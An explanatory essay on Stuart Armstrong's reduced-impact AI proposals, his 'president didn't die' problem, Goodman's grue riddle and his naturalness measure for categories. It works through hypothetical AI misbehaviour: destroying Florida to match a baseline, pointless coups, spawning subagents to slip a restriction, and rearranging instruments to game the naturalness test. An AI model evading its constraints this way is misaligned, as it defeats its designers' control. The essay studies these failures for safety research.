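# Stuart Armstrong on grue, bleen and natural categories for reduced-impact AI

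## Reduced-impact AI and the problem of extending good behaviour

Reduced-impact AI is a proposed way of making a powerful AI system safe without first telling it what humans value. The designer gives the system an ordinary goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam, and adds a penalty for making the world very different from how it would be if the system had never been switched on. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, worked on the idea for several years. In June and July 2015 he took up the broader problem of how to make an AI that behaves well under one condition also behave well when that condition fails. He concluded that the AI's values must be based on natural categories, and he used a puzzle from the philosophy of science to show how hard such categories are to define.

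Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) describe the design at length in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, released in 2017. They start from the claim that harmless goals become dangerous as an AI grows more capable. A weak AI with the goal of curing a person's cancer will look for compounds that attack cancer cells. A very powerful one may find that killing the patient also destroys every cancer cell in her body. The usual remedy is to add safety clauses to the goal (don't kill anyone, don't imprison anyone), but the list has to grow with the AI's power. A general limit on impact would make the list unnecessary.

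### The penalty and its baseline

A reduced-impact AI maximises

U = u − μR

Here u is the active goal, R is a penalty that rises with the AI's impact on the world, and μ is a number that sets how heavily the penalty counts. The goal u needs an upper bound, because an AI that gained value from every additional paperclip could accept any penalty if it made enough of them. If its gains stop at a thousand paperclips, it has little reason to make more. If u runs from 0 to 1 and doing nothing incurs no penalty, any plan with μR above 1 is worse for the AI than doing nothing.

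Choosing μ is difficult. Designers could start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful. But Armstrong and Levinstein point out that a million small reductions might change nothing and the next one might take the AI straight past the safe range into dangerous behaviour. There may be no safe range at all, since even the news that the AI had done something could affect the world.

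The AI measures its impact by comparison with a world in which it never turns on. The two authors imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X ("not X") the event that it does not. The AI estimates how the world is likely to go given X and given ¬X, and R measures the gap between the two estimates. The gas gives ¬X a probability above zero, without which the comparison would be meaningless. That probability can be tiny, so the designers will still almost certainly get to use their AI.

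Strictly speaking, every action changes everything. Eating apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast might sway one voter and decide a close election. Armstrong and Levinstein do not want to count that as high impact, because many other trivial events could have swung the same election. They therefore compare probabilities, which reflect only what the AI can foresee, and describe the world coarsely, using a long list of varied facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The list should have millions or billions of entries, so that an AI could hardly gain great power without changing some of them. It must leave out anything tied too closely to X, such as the AI's own electricity consumption.

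Write V for the full list of values in a given world. One version of the penalty is then

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

where the maximum runs over all possible lists of values. Small numbers expose a weakness in this version. Take 100 independent yes-or-no facts, each with even odds if the AI stays off, and suppose that the active AI pushes every one of them to 90 per cent. The likeliest single combination now has a probability of 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.00003. R is therefore only about 0.00003, although every fact on the list has moved a long way. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and Armstrong (2017), in *Low impact versus low side effects*, describes a plainer distance that avoids the trouble: give each variable a weight and add up the deviations. A hundred large deviations then make a large sum.

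A penalty over the whole world may also be dangerous. Armstrong had sketched the many-variable measure in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact*, and a commenter there argued that it would drive an AI to intervene on a massive scale. Suppose an AI answers a question with "yes", someone who sees the answer sneezes, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. The AI could bring the world back towards its baseline by destroying Florida as the hurricane would have. Another commenter replied that R compares the AI's own predictions, and that an AI which cannot tell which sneeze will stop which hurricane will see almost no difference between its two forecasts. Such an AI can also always do nothing, so with a bounded goal it will never accept a large penalty. The reply seems right for an AI that cannot trace the chain of events, but it helps less against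 one that can, such as the AI in the Florida example.

Low impact and low side effects are related aims that both penalise distance from a baseline. Armstrong distinguishes them using the average surface temperature of Venus. Suppose it rises by one degree while an AI is working on a cure for cancer. Most people would gladly accept a slightly warmer Venus in exchange for the cure, so an AI meant to avoid harmful side effects should give that temperature very little weight. For a low-impact AI, the same rise would be a disaster, because only an immensely powerful AI could warm a distant planet, and the change would mean that containment had failed. A low-impact AI should therefore probably give Venus's temperature more weight than anything on Earth.

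The two approaches also differ in whether the AI can reach its baseline. A low-impact AI can reach it by doing nothing. An AI with the other aim is trying to reach a world with no cancer and no terrible side effects. That may be impossible, in which case the AI must trade one shortfall against another. In Armstrong's example, it might take control of every human brain, accept a small penalty for the metal in people's heads, and direct human behaviour so that all the other variables match the baseline.

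### An AI that is nice if the president dies

A low-impact AI that works as intended is not much use, because its penalty on impact blocks large benefits as well as large harms. For example, it would not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Armstrong proposed having two AIs aim a laser at the asteroid together, each designed to be low-impact on the assumption that the other is off, but this works only while neither discovers that the other is on. For anything more flexible, he needed an AI that behaves well under an assumption to keep behaving well when that assumption is false.

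On 8 June 2015 Armstrong restated the problem without mentioning impact. In his example, the US president may or may not die of natural causes on the next 1 April. Programmers have somehow built an AI that will be "nice" if the president dies. If the president lives, the AI's behaviour is unspecified and may be dangerous. Armstrong asked whether the programmers can extend the niceness to the world in which the president lives. Here X is the president's death, the case in which the AI is certain to behave well.

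Armstrong deliberately leaves "nice" undefined. The term covers an AI that does almost nothing as well as one that does good. The puzzle assumes that nobody can define niceness, because anyone who could would simply require it in both worlds. Armstrong chose an event that is large but not overwhelming, between the beat of a butterfly's wing and an asteroid strike. He also wanted it to be undeniably public, like the death of a president, so that the two worlds would differ in other visible ways too. If the event were a blocked signal in a wire, the worlds could otherwise look alike.

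To show that there is a real difficulty, he added a vice-president who is a warmonger and will start a nuclear war on coming to power, but is otherwise harmless. Overthrowing this person on 2 April would then be a nice thing to do if the president had died the day before. Two different rules would lead the AI to do it:

| The AI's rule | President dies (X) | President lives (¬X) |
|---|---|---|
| If the vice-president becomes president, launch a coup | Coup, which prevents a nuclear war | No coup |
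| Launch a coup on 2 April | Coup, which prevents a nuclear war | Coup with no war to prevent |

Given X, the rules are equivalent, so the AI's behaviour doesn't reveal which one it follows. One commenter proposed programming the AI to check whether the president is alive before it acts. Armstrong agreed that this would solve the coup problem. But the coup was only an example, and programmers can patch only the failures they have thought of.

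Another commenter objected that the problem is ill-posed, because to "extend the niceness" is to modify the AI and nobody had said which modifications count as extensions. Armstrong answered that the challenge was to do it without defining niceness. But the commenter was asking how people judging a proposed solution could tell that it was one. Armstrong replied that he thought niceness could be extended without knowing what that means, and that he was working on a way to do it. The commenter granted that somebody might succeed without knowing it, but asked how they would find out.

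Armstrong had no answer to that objection in the exchange, and intuitive judgement answers only part of it. People can recognise a pointless coup as a failure without a definition of niceness, so some proposed extensions are plainly wrong. A designer might also be able to check a structural property, such as whether the AI's values secretly depend on X, without defining niceness. Armstrong later took this approach. But an AI could have the right structure and still behave badly, so much of the objection stands.

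### Six failed solutions

Two days later, on 10 June, Armstrong went through six ways of solving the problem and explained why each of them fails.

The simplest approach is to assume that niceness will carry over by itself. This fails as a general rule, since an AI that launches a coup on 2 April is perfectly nice given X. In *New(ish) AI control ideas*, his running index of proposals, Armstrong treats it as a key principle that designers should never expect a system to behave nicely by default.

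Experiments on language models in 2026 had mixed results on how far good behaviour carries over, though none tested Armstrong's proposal. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do wrong in invented dilemmas. In very similar test dilemmas, its rate of misconduct fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its ethics brought the rate down to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set, in which the AI advises users on their own dilemmas, worked as well on the test as the largest set of examples closely resembling it, and better on a broader audit. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended conduct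 they were trained on beforehand. The result closest to the coup is in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned four small open models on answers that recommend selection by sex where it is appropriate, as in animal breeding. The models' rate of misaligned answers to questions about equality between men and women rose from 0.6–3.4 per cent to 29–51 per cent, while their results on general alignment tests barely changed. The researchers picked their topics to provoke the effect, so the figures are weak evidence of how common it is. Developers also cannot yet count on foreseeing such transfers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, lists anticipating how training will shape a model's alignment among the reasons Anthropic needs research into the inner workings of its models.

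If trouble arises because the AI behaves differently given X and given ¬X, forbidding it to condition on X may not help. The AI can instead condition on something that nearly always goes with X, such as news reports of the president's death, or a combination of events that would be almost impossible had the president lived. If its designers ban the news reports as well, the AI can use another substitute, and a public event has a great many.

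A more drastic design makes the AI believe X whatever the evidence. It would stay nice because it would always believe it was in the world where it is nice. But since it cannot doubt X, it must explain contrary evidence by changing its other beliefs. If the president appears on television, the AI infers a conspiracy to conceal the death. The longer it investigates without finding the conspirators, the larger and more powerful it must suppose them to be, and physically unfakeable proof that the president is alive would convince it that the laws of physics are wrong. Its actions in the real world could be wild, because it would be behaving nicely for a world full of hidden conspiracies.

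Daniel Dewey, another AI safety researcher, suggested a variant that leaves the AI's beliefs intact. The AI keeps a full collection of models of the world and updates them normally, but ¬X is changed to X before any model makes a prediction. This edit to the data is tiny, but the world that the edited data describe may be very different from the real one. If the vice-president is certain to start a nuclear war on taking office, the AI will learn accurately about the peaceful country around it, yet act as though it were in a nuclear wasteland. In Armstrong's example, the AI overhears at a flower show that roses grow badly in southern Quebec. It concludes that it must write to the Third God-Emperor of America, who does not exist, and advise him to give up a protectorate that it believes has been misreporting its harvests.

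Armstrong compares the two designs by imagining both AIs in Paris, supposing the war would have left the city a crater. The one that disbelieves the truth decides that somebody has hidden the crater behind fake buildings. The one with altered models sees an intact army barracks and starts digging under the "rubble" to find out what is left of the barracks.

The last two attempts use a Bayes net, which is a diagram of how uncertain facts depend on one another. Each fact is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it directly. Each node has a probability for each of its possible values, given the values of the nodes that point to it. For example, an arrow might run from the president's death to "warmongering president", and from there to "nuclear war". Once we know whether a warmonger holds office, how that person got there no longer affects the probability of war,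 so the "warmongering president" node "screens off" the death.

The designers could let the AI's decisions depend only on nodes below X in the diagram, never on X itself. The AI is nice given X, and the same values of those nodes lead to the same decisions whether or not X is true, so it should also be nice given ¬X. (The argument also requires every situation that can arise under ¬X to be possible under X. If the president's death makes war certain, the AI's good behaviour given X doesn't show how it would act in peacetime.) Armstrong objects that "decision" is too loose a term. The AI may decide to build a subagent, a second AI that works on its behalf, which will find out whether X is true and act differently depending on the answer. Building the subagent counts as a single decision that the AI can make using only the permitted nodes, so the restriction fails if the subagent's behaviour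 under ¬X is not nice.

So Armstrong moved the restriction from the AI's decisions to its values. The AI must now rank whole worlds, using only the nodes below X, and a subagent no longer offers an obvious way out, because the ranking covers whatever the subagent brings about. This works if the nodes are sensible ones. "Nuclear war" is a sensible node. But the formal rules for a Bayes net equally permit a node, call it N, that means "nuclear war if X, and peace if ¬X". Compare an AI that loses one point of value if there is a nuclear war with an AI that loses one point if N is true:

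| World | Is N true? | Value to an AI averse to nuclear war | Value to an AI averse to N |
|---|---|---|---|
| President dies, war | Yes | −1 | −1 |
| President dies, peace | No | 0 | 0 |
| President lives, war | No | −1 | 0 |
| President lives, peace | Yes | 0 | −1 |

If the president dies, the two AIs agree about everything and both try to prevent the war, but if the president lives, the AI averse to N would prefer war to peace. Armstrong and Levinstein encounter the same kind of concept in their work on the laser, where X means that the other AI is on. As long as the other AI stays off, "nothing happens if ¬X, and a nuclear war starts if X" correctly describes low impact. They would like to exclude such concepts as artificial, but they know of no easy way to tell them from natural ones. They trace this difficulty to the philosopher Nelson Goodman and his invented colour words "grue" and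 "bleen".

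## Grue, bleen and what makes a category natural

The artificial node N fits everything the programmers know about their AI's good behaviour but goes wrong only in the case they know nothing about. Goodman found the same difficulty in ordinary prediction and presented it in lectures at the University of London in May 1953, which he later published as *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (fourth edition, 1983).

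### The riddle and Armstrong's version of it

Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. Most people would take this as evidence that all emeralds are green, including those still in the ground. Goodman picks a future time t and introduces the word "grue". A thing examined before t is grue if and only if it is green, and any other thing is grue if and only if it is blue. "Bleen" swaps the two colours. Since t has not yet come, every emerald examined so far is grue as well as green. If a generalisation gains support from its instances, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally. Yet the second implies that emeralds first examined after t will be blue. No emerald has to change colour for this to be true, because the green ones would be those that people examined before t.

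Philosophers knew long before Goodman that a pattern can continue in many ways. Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, argues that Goodman's new step was to show that the definitions are symmetrical. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" contrived and would define it as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen". Any formal objection to grue therefore seems to have a matching objection to green.

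Armstrong changed the definition. He takes a set of time intervals and lets X mean that the present moment falls inside it. An object is grue if it is green given X and blue given ¬X. The symmetry survives:

| Word | Given X | Given ¬X |
|---|---|---|
| Grue | Green | Blue |
| Bleen | Blue | Green |
| Green | Grue | Bleen |
| Blue | Bleen | Grue |

In this version, a grue object changes colour whenever X switches. If X means that it is day, anyone can find out whether a stone is grue by watching it through the night, and much of Goodman's puzzle disappears. But X can also be a fact unrelated to time, such as the president's death. Then the whole puzzle remains, because the programmers have evidence of niceness for only one value of X.

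Armstrong also distinguishes "grue" from "currently grue". An object is currently grue at a given moment if it is green and X holds, or if it is blue and X fails. An ordinary emerald is currently grue all day and stops being so at nightfall. N has the same form, with war and peace in place of green and blue.

### The usual answers

An obvious objection to grue is that it mentions a time and green does not. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed limiting induction to purely qualitative predicates, which do not refer to particular times or places. Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, explains why this fails. A ban on words that openly refer to a time would allow "grue", because it is a single word, while a ban on words that could be defined by referring to a time would exclude every predicate, including "green". Some writers also object that t is arbitrary, since each choice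 of t gives a different grue. *The New Riddle of Induction*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the grue-speaker's reply that there are just as many versions of green.

Armstrong briefly considers complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program for grue needs a clock and an extra branch if the programming language has green and blue built in, but if grue and bleen are built in instead, the program for green needs them. Changing the language alters complexity by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translation program. That amount hardly matters for large bodies of data, but the definitions of green and grue differ by only one clause, so here it can determine which is simpler.

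Requiring definitions to use the vocabulary of fundamental physics would make the definition of grue about twice as long as that of green, as Pruss (2023) notes. But a short definition in that vocabulary can still describe a property that nobody should use to make predictions. His example is being "pogatively charged", which applies to things that are positively charged and observed before a certain time, and to things that are negatively charged and not observed before it. Charge is so basic in physics that this definition is far shorter than any physical definition of green. A commenter on Armstrong's post improved the complexity answer by counting only the complexity that a hypothesis adds to everything else we know. Given what we know about stones, a colour that changes at a set time adds a great deal. This answer, however, depends on facts about the world as well as on the form of the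 definitions.

Goodman himself stopped looking for a formal difference. David Hume had traced predictions to habits that past regularities create in us, and Goodman objected that only some regularities create them. For example, every word his audience had heard him speak came before the last sentence of his lecture, but this gave them no reason to think that he would never speak again. Green has an advantage over grue because it is entrenched, meaning that people have often used it to make predictions. Accuracy alone could not explain this advantage, since every emerald found to be green before t was also grue. The advantage comes from which word people actually used, so Goodman concludes that the roots of inductive validity lie in our use of language.

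This describes human practice well, but it seems to make sound prediction depend on which words people happen to use. A people with a long history of saying "grue" would be just as entitled to expect blue emeralds. *The New Riddle of Induction* tries to repair the answer by extending entrenchment back into evolution. An animal that must tell edible blue berries from poisonous green ones needs eyes that always respond the same way to the same wavelength, and it would gain no advantage if that response changed at a certain date. One reader called this circular, because our belief in evolution rests on induction. The reply was that evolution served as a premise, not a conclusion. That is fair if the aim is to explain why green works, but a determined grue-speaker need not accept the premise.

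Other philosophers hold that some properties are natural regardless of what anyone says about them. W. V. Quine proposed that induction should use only terms for natural kinds, such as green. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that our sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection and that science later refines it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, David Lewis held that there is a property for every set of actual and possible objects, including grue, but that only a few properties are perfectly natural and the rest are natural to some lesser degree. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, Lewis (1983) gives the example of the discovery that neutrinos are not all alike. Since everyone already knew that different neutrinos belong to different sets, what physicists learned was that a natural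 property divides them.

*Naturalness and induction* (Pruss, 2021) shows that preferring the more natural property, as we might prefer green to grue, can give the wrong verdict. Green is physically complicated because it depends on how an object reflects and emits light under "normal conditions", which are hard to specify. Emitting no visible light is much simpler. Pruss defines "eblite" things as those that exist wholly before 2100 and emit no visible light, or exist wholly after 2100 and glow white. Eblite is more natural than green in Lewis's sense, and every snowflake so far has been eblite, but we should not expect next century's snow to glow. Pruss suggests measuring a property's complexity in terms of the properties we can observe directly, which are natural "for us".

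Shamik Dasgupta poses a deeper challenge to Lewis's followers. He defines "shmatural" properties, which stand to natural ones as grue stands to green, and asks why anyone should care more about naturalness than shmaturalness. Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, replies that a rival meaning threatens the objectivity of a claim only if it is as natural as the original, and that shmaturalness is far less natural. He accepts that using naturalness to defend naturalness may not persuade Dasgupta, but he aims to show that a believer in naturalness can reasonably remain unpersuaded by the challenge. Someone programming an AI also needs a procedure for finding out which properties are natural, which Sider's reply doesn't provide.

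### Two emeralds and a prior

Another approach is to use probability theory. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing any evidence, and updates it as observations come in. Giving "all emeralds are grue" a very low prior records a preference for green without explaining it. Neth (2026) shows in *Gruesome predictions* that trying to be impartial does not produce that preference either.

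Two emeralds are each green or blue, and an emerald is grue if it is green and observed first or blue and observed second. One impartial-looking rule gives equal probability to zero, one and two green emeralds. Another gives equal probability to zero, one and two grue emeralds. Under either rule, the two orders that yield one emerald of each kind have probability 1/6 each.

| Outcome | In grue terms | Equal chances for each number of green stones | Equal chances for each number of grue stones |
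|---|---|---|---|
| GG | One grue, one bleen | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| GB | Both grue | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BG | Both bleen | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| BB | One grue, one bleen | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Under either prior, the first stone has an even chance of being green, and if it is, the outcome must be GG or GB. Under the first prior, the probability that the second stone is also green is then 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3. Under the second, it is 1/6 ÷ (1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, so seeing a green stone is evidence that the next one will be blue. Giving all four outcomes a probability of 1/4 avoids choosing between these priors but prevents any learning. With a hundred stones and the same kind of uniform prior, someone who had seen 99 green ones would still give the last a probability of 1/2 of being green.

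Bayesians often also require exchangeability, which means that the order of the colours should not affect the probability. With two stones, both priors satisfy it. With three, where the second and third stones are grue if they are blue, the grue-based prior gives GBB a probability of 1/4 and BBG only 1/12, although each contains one green stone and two blue ones. Exchangeability therefore rules that prior out. But the grue-speaker can demand exchangeability for grue and bleen, which rules out the ordinary prior instead. Neth suggests breaking the tie with an assumption about how we come across emeralds, which holds whichever language we speak. If we pick emeralds at random and their colours do not depend on when we look, the order of colours should not matter. He adds that a thoroughgoing subjectivist could still see no objective way to choose.

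### Armstrong's answer

On 6 July 2015 Armstrong proposed that a category is natural only relative to the universe we live in and the evidence we expect to find there.

Armstrong observes that, in our world, we usually learn about colour and time separately. In a lit basement we can see that a stone is green without knowing whether it is day or night, and we can learn the time from a clock without learning the colour of anything. We do not learn whether an object is "currently grue" in this independent way. Suppose that X means it is day, and that a woman in the basement is 99 per cent sure that a stone is green but has no idea of the time. Her probability that it is currently grue is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as if she had never looked at the stone. When she sees a clock, that probability rises to 0.99 or falls to 0.01, while her confidence that the stone is green does not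 change. Armstrong concludes that green is natural for us, given the time of day, and that "currently grue" is not.

Richard Swinburne had noticed much the same asymmetry in 1968. *The New Riddle of Induction* illustrates it with a princess of the Kingdom of Grue, who wakes from a drugged sleep not knowing whether t has passed and has to name the colour of a green emerald. To answer correctly in her own language, she would have to be able to tell the date by sight. A grue-speaker can tell the mirror-image story about a princess who says "green", so the example does not settle the matter by logic alone.

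Norton's answer to the symmetry between green and grue is that the grue-speaker can keep it perfect only by redescribing everything that could break it, including clocks, prisms and eyes. He compares this to a night in which all lengths and times double and all masses halve. Leaving gravity aside, we could not detect the change using any law of physics. An emerald would start to reflect infrared light at half the old frequency, but every instrument for measuring colour would have shifted to match. He thinks we should then say that only the units have changed. In the same way, a complete grue science would be our own science in other words, so induction would not have to choose between them. If the redescription is incomplete, we can use the facts that still separate green from grue, such as the fact that gems of the same type generally share a colour.

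Armstrong used an invented planet to show that such facts could have been different. Chiron Beta Prime has one large blue sun and several small green ones. Some green suns are always in the sky, while the blue sun rises and sets. Emeralds there always look green, and sapphires always look blue. Diamonds look green when only the green suns are up and blue when the blue sun is up too. The inhabitants call diamonds grue and find the word useful. For the example to fit Armstrong's definition, X has to mean that the blue sun is down. He wrote the opposite, which would make the diamonds bleen.

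These people can recognise a diamond by its hardness, so they can learn that a stone is grue without knowing the time or seeing its colour. Bleen seems ridiculous to them because nothing on their planet is bleen unless somebody builds it, for example as a screen with a timer. On a second planet, Pholus Delta Secundus, the main sun is green and the minor ones are blue, and bleen is the everyday word. Armstrong does not conclude that people may choose any categories they like. The first planet's inhabitants use "grue" for what we call white, a tendency to reflect both blue and green light. The same laws of physics hold on both worlds, so the two words refer to the same thing.

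His other example, energy, shows that a real quantity can be a natural category even if its definition is long and sounds worse than grue's. A philosopher proposes adding together the inverse of an object's distance from the centre of the Earth, the square of its speed, its temperature above absolute zero, and some complicated terms for its shape and composition, each with its own weight, and calling the total "energy". This is a good category because the total stays constant in an isolated system while its parts change. If we replace the inverse of the distance with the inverse cube, the sum becomes useless, unless space has five dimensions. Gravitational potential falls off with distance to the power of n − 2 in a space of n dimensions, so the plain inverse is right for three.

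None of this refutes a committed grue-speaker, because the evidence people expect depends on their prior, and someone with a strange enough prior would expect strange evidence. This isn't a problem for Armstrong, because he needs to choose between categories for an AI that already predicts the world well, and such an AI in effect already uses green rather than grue.

### Objections from the commenters

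One commenter thought colour a bad example of a natural category, because the human visual system judges colour from context, memory and expectation, and identical pixels can look blue in one picture and yellow in another. The commenter asked whether Armstrong would be happy to use "soothing music" instead. Armstrong replied that grue and bleen are the standard example, and that the frequency of the light plus some outside conditions gives a fairly rigorous definition of colour, though it only partly matches colour as people experience it. The commenter answered that those conditions are very hard to specify. This weakens the example, but the argument needs only some feature that people can detect without knowing X, and "nuclear war" would do as well.

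Another commenter showed that grue on Chiron Beta Prime is not quite our white. Diamonds and turquoises are both grue there, but turquoise is not white. Inhabitants with red torches would find that some grue stones shine brightly in red light and others do not. Armstrong agreed that their grue covers many colours, including white and turquoise. The two vocabularies therefore match less neatly than he had suggested. The commenter added that red torches might be a recent invention, in which case what is natural would depend on technology as well as on the universe. That fits Armstrong's view that naturalness depends on expected evidence, since a new instrument changes what people can expect to observe.

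A third commenter argued that naturalness depends on the agent, since grue and bleen would be the simplest categories for an agent with an internal lamp that changed colour every so often. Armstrong's account can accommodate this case because the lamp alters the evidence that the agent expects. But then two agents in the same world can disagree about what is natural, and an AI with unfamiliar sensors might find some of our categories contrived and some of its own obvious. Armstrong also warned that a powerful AI could change its evidence by rearranging the world until a category like "currently bleen" became easy to observe.

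## Armstrong's numerical test for a natural category

On 6 July 2015 Armstrong also turned his example of the stone in the basement into a numerical measure. It scores how natural a category is relative to one particular X, rather than in general. This is enough for his purpose because the programmers already know which X worries them.

### From four weights to one number

Let Z be a yes-or-no category such as "the stone is green". The AI gives a probability to each of the four combinations of X and Z. After an observation, it multiplies each probability by how likely the observation was under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Armstrong works with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition.

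Only the differences between the four log-weights matter, because a constant added to all of them disappears in the rescaling. That leaves three free dimensions, so every possible update is a mixture of three basic changes (∧ means "and"):

| What the AI learns | X∧Z | ¬X∧Z | X∧¬Z | ¬X∧¬Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for X | +a | −a | +a | −a |
| Evidence for Z | +b | +b | −b | −b |
| Evidence that X and Z agree | +c | −c | −c | +c |

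For a natural category, Armstrong permits evidence about X, evidence about Z and any mixture of the two, but not evidence about whether X and Z agree. He excludes this because Z could really be "X XOR Z′", meaning that exactly one of X and Z′ is true, where Z′ is an ordinary natural category. Any plain evidence about Z′ would then be evidence about whether X and Z agree.

Three dimensions less two permitted ones leave a single quantity to hold constant. Add the weights of X∧Z and ¬X∧¬Z and subtract the other two. The a's and b's cancel, while the forbidden change contributes 4c. Let p, q, r and s be the probabilities of the four combinations after some evidence e, in the order of the table's columns. The quantity is then

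L(e) = log [ ps / (qr) ]

Statisticians call this the log odds ratio. It equals the log odds of Z given X minus the log odds of Z given ¬X, and it is defined only when all four probabilities are above zero. Armstrong writes E for the expected evidence, meaning the observations the AI expects to make and their probabilities. His "XE-naturalness measure" is the variance of L over E. If the measure is zero, Z is natural given X and E; the higher it is, the less natural Z is.

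The measure also detects artificial categories that do not use XOR. Suppose Z means "a flood if X, and a good harvest if ¬X". News of heavy rain changes the odds of Z much more given X than given ¬X, so L changes. Armstrong notes in his next post, *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, that swapping X and ¬X reverses the sign of L but leaves its variance unchanged. The same test therefore works whether the known good behaviour occurs under X or under ¬X.

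X and Z can score zero without being independent, because the test requires only that L stay the same whatever the AI observes, while independence requires L to be zero. Let X mean that it is day and Z that a certain shop is open. The AI gives "day and open" and "night and closed" a probability of 0.4 each, and the other two combinations 0.1 each. The odds ratio is 0.4 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 16. Seeing a clock that favours day by 9 to 1 changes the probabilities to 0.72 for day and open, 0.18 for day and closed, 0.02 for night and open, and 0.08 for night and closed. The odds ratio is still 16, although the probability that the shop is open has risen from 0.5 to 0.74.

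Armstrong originally wanted to formalise two expectations: that we would get separate evidence about colour and time, and that learning about the time would not change our view of the colour. His measure is looser because it requires only the separate evidence.

### Green and "currently grue"

Armstrong explained the test with diagrams and algebra and gave no numerical example, but a small one is easy to construct. X again means that it is day. A stone is either green or blue, all four combinations of colour and time start at 0.25, and each observation favours one answer by 9 to 1. Using natural logarithms:

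| Observation | Day, green | Day, blue | Night, green | Night, blue | L for "green" | L for "currently grue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stone looks green | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | +4.39 |
| Stone looks blue | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | −4.39 |
| Clock shows day | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Clock shows night | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

After a glance that suggests green, the odds that the stone is currently grue are 9 to 1 if it is day and 1 to 9 if it is night. The ratio between those odds is 81, and ln 81 is about 4.39. If the AI expects to look at stones and clocks equally often, L for "currently grue" averages zero and has a variance of half the square of 4.39, or about 9.7, while the variance for "green" is zero.

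These verdicts depend entirely on the instruments, which is why Armstrong worried about an AI that rearranges the world. Suppose the AI has smashed the clocks, hidden everything in boxes and left only "currently grue" detectors, again reliable by 9 to 1. A positive reading raises the probabilities of "day, green" and "night, blue" to 0.45 each. L for "currently grue" now stays at zero, while L for "green" becomes plus or minus 4.39, with a variance of 19.3. The verdicts have reversed, even though the stones and the laws of optics are the same.

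An AI whose values must use natural categories could therefore escape the restriction by rebuilding its surroundings. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong proposes defining E as an imaginary random sampling of space when the AIs start, which they cannot physically affect. Detectors that an AI builds later make no difference. The AI must still estimate what such a sampling would find, so the scores can be no more accurate than that estimate.

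### Almost natural categories

In practice no category will score exactly zero. Armstrong imagines someone writing a note that either an object is green and the sun has not yet set, or it is not green and the sun has set. An AI that gives the note any credence then has evidence linking the object's colour to whether the sun has set. If one observation in a hundred is such a note, and the AI trusts it at odds of 9 to 1, even "green" scores 0.19.

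So the designers must accept a low score, and Armstrong knows of no principled way to decide how low. A category that matches a natural one with high probability and an unnatural one otherwise could also easily score below a fixed cut-off. For example, a hidden random draw could make Y mean "green" with a probability of 99 per cent and "currently grue" with a probability of 1 per cent. If there are only stones and clocks to observe, Y scores about 0.004, although it is a corrupted version of "green".

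Armstrong responds by comparing categories with one another. He calls Z "XE-almost natural" if no category with a lower score agrees with Z whenever X holds, and he adds matching conditions for the other combinations of X and Z. "Currently grue" fails because "green" agrees with it all day and scores lower. Y fails for the same reason. Armstrong wanted to exclude any category that is a blend of more natural ones, but he was not certain that this definition did so.

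The example of the notes suggests that Armstrong's doubt was justified, though this calculation is not his. If one observation in a hundred is a strange note and the rest are split equally between stones and clocks, "green" scores 0.193 and Y scores 0.189. Since Y agrees with "green" all day, the definition implies that "green" is not almost natural. Y scores lower because the random element slightly weakens the connection between the category and the stone's colour at night. Each note therefore moves L by 4.31 instead of 4.39, which lowers the variance by more than the ordinary colour evidence raises it. In this example, a small enough amount of randomness improves the score however rare the notes are. The definition would have to exclude such random blends, but it was supposed to make the idea of a "blend" precise.

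The AI's good behaviour depends on the exclusion. In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong says that if the rules against decomposing a category fail, nothing guarantees that niceness will extend to the other side of X. He thought that nothing would then push the AI towards harm or hold it back from it, and that this could be dangerous enough.

The measure extends easily to categories with more than two values. If Z can take n values, there are 2n log-weights, of which 2n − 1 are free. Evidence about X uses one dimension and evidence about Z uses n − 1, so n − 1 quantities must stay constant. For a stone that may be green, blue or red, two quantities must stay constant. Armstrong takes the largest variance as the overall score. He adds that comparing variables with different numbers of values might require an adjustment.

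### When an ordinary category fails

"Nuclear war" is Armstrong's standard example of a natural category, but he did not calculate its score. The example of a warmongering vice-president in *The president didn't die*, his post about the six failed solutions, can be used to check it. Here X is the president's death. Suppose that with a harmless vice-president, the probability of war is 0.01 whether or not the president dies. With a warmonger, it is 0.9 if the president dies and still 0.01 if not.

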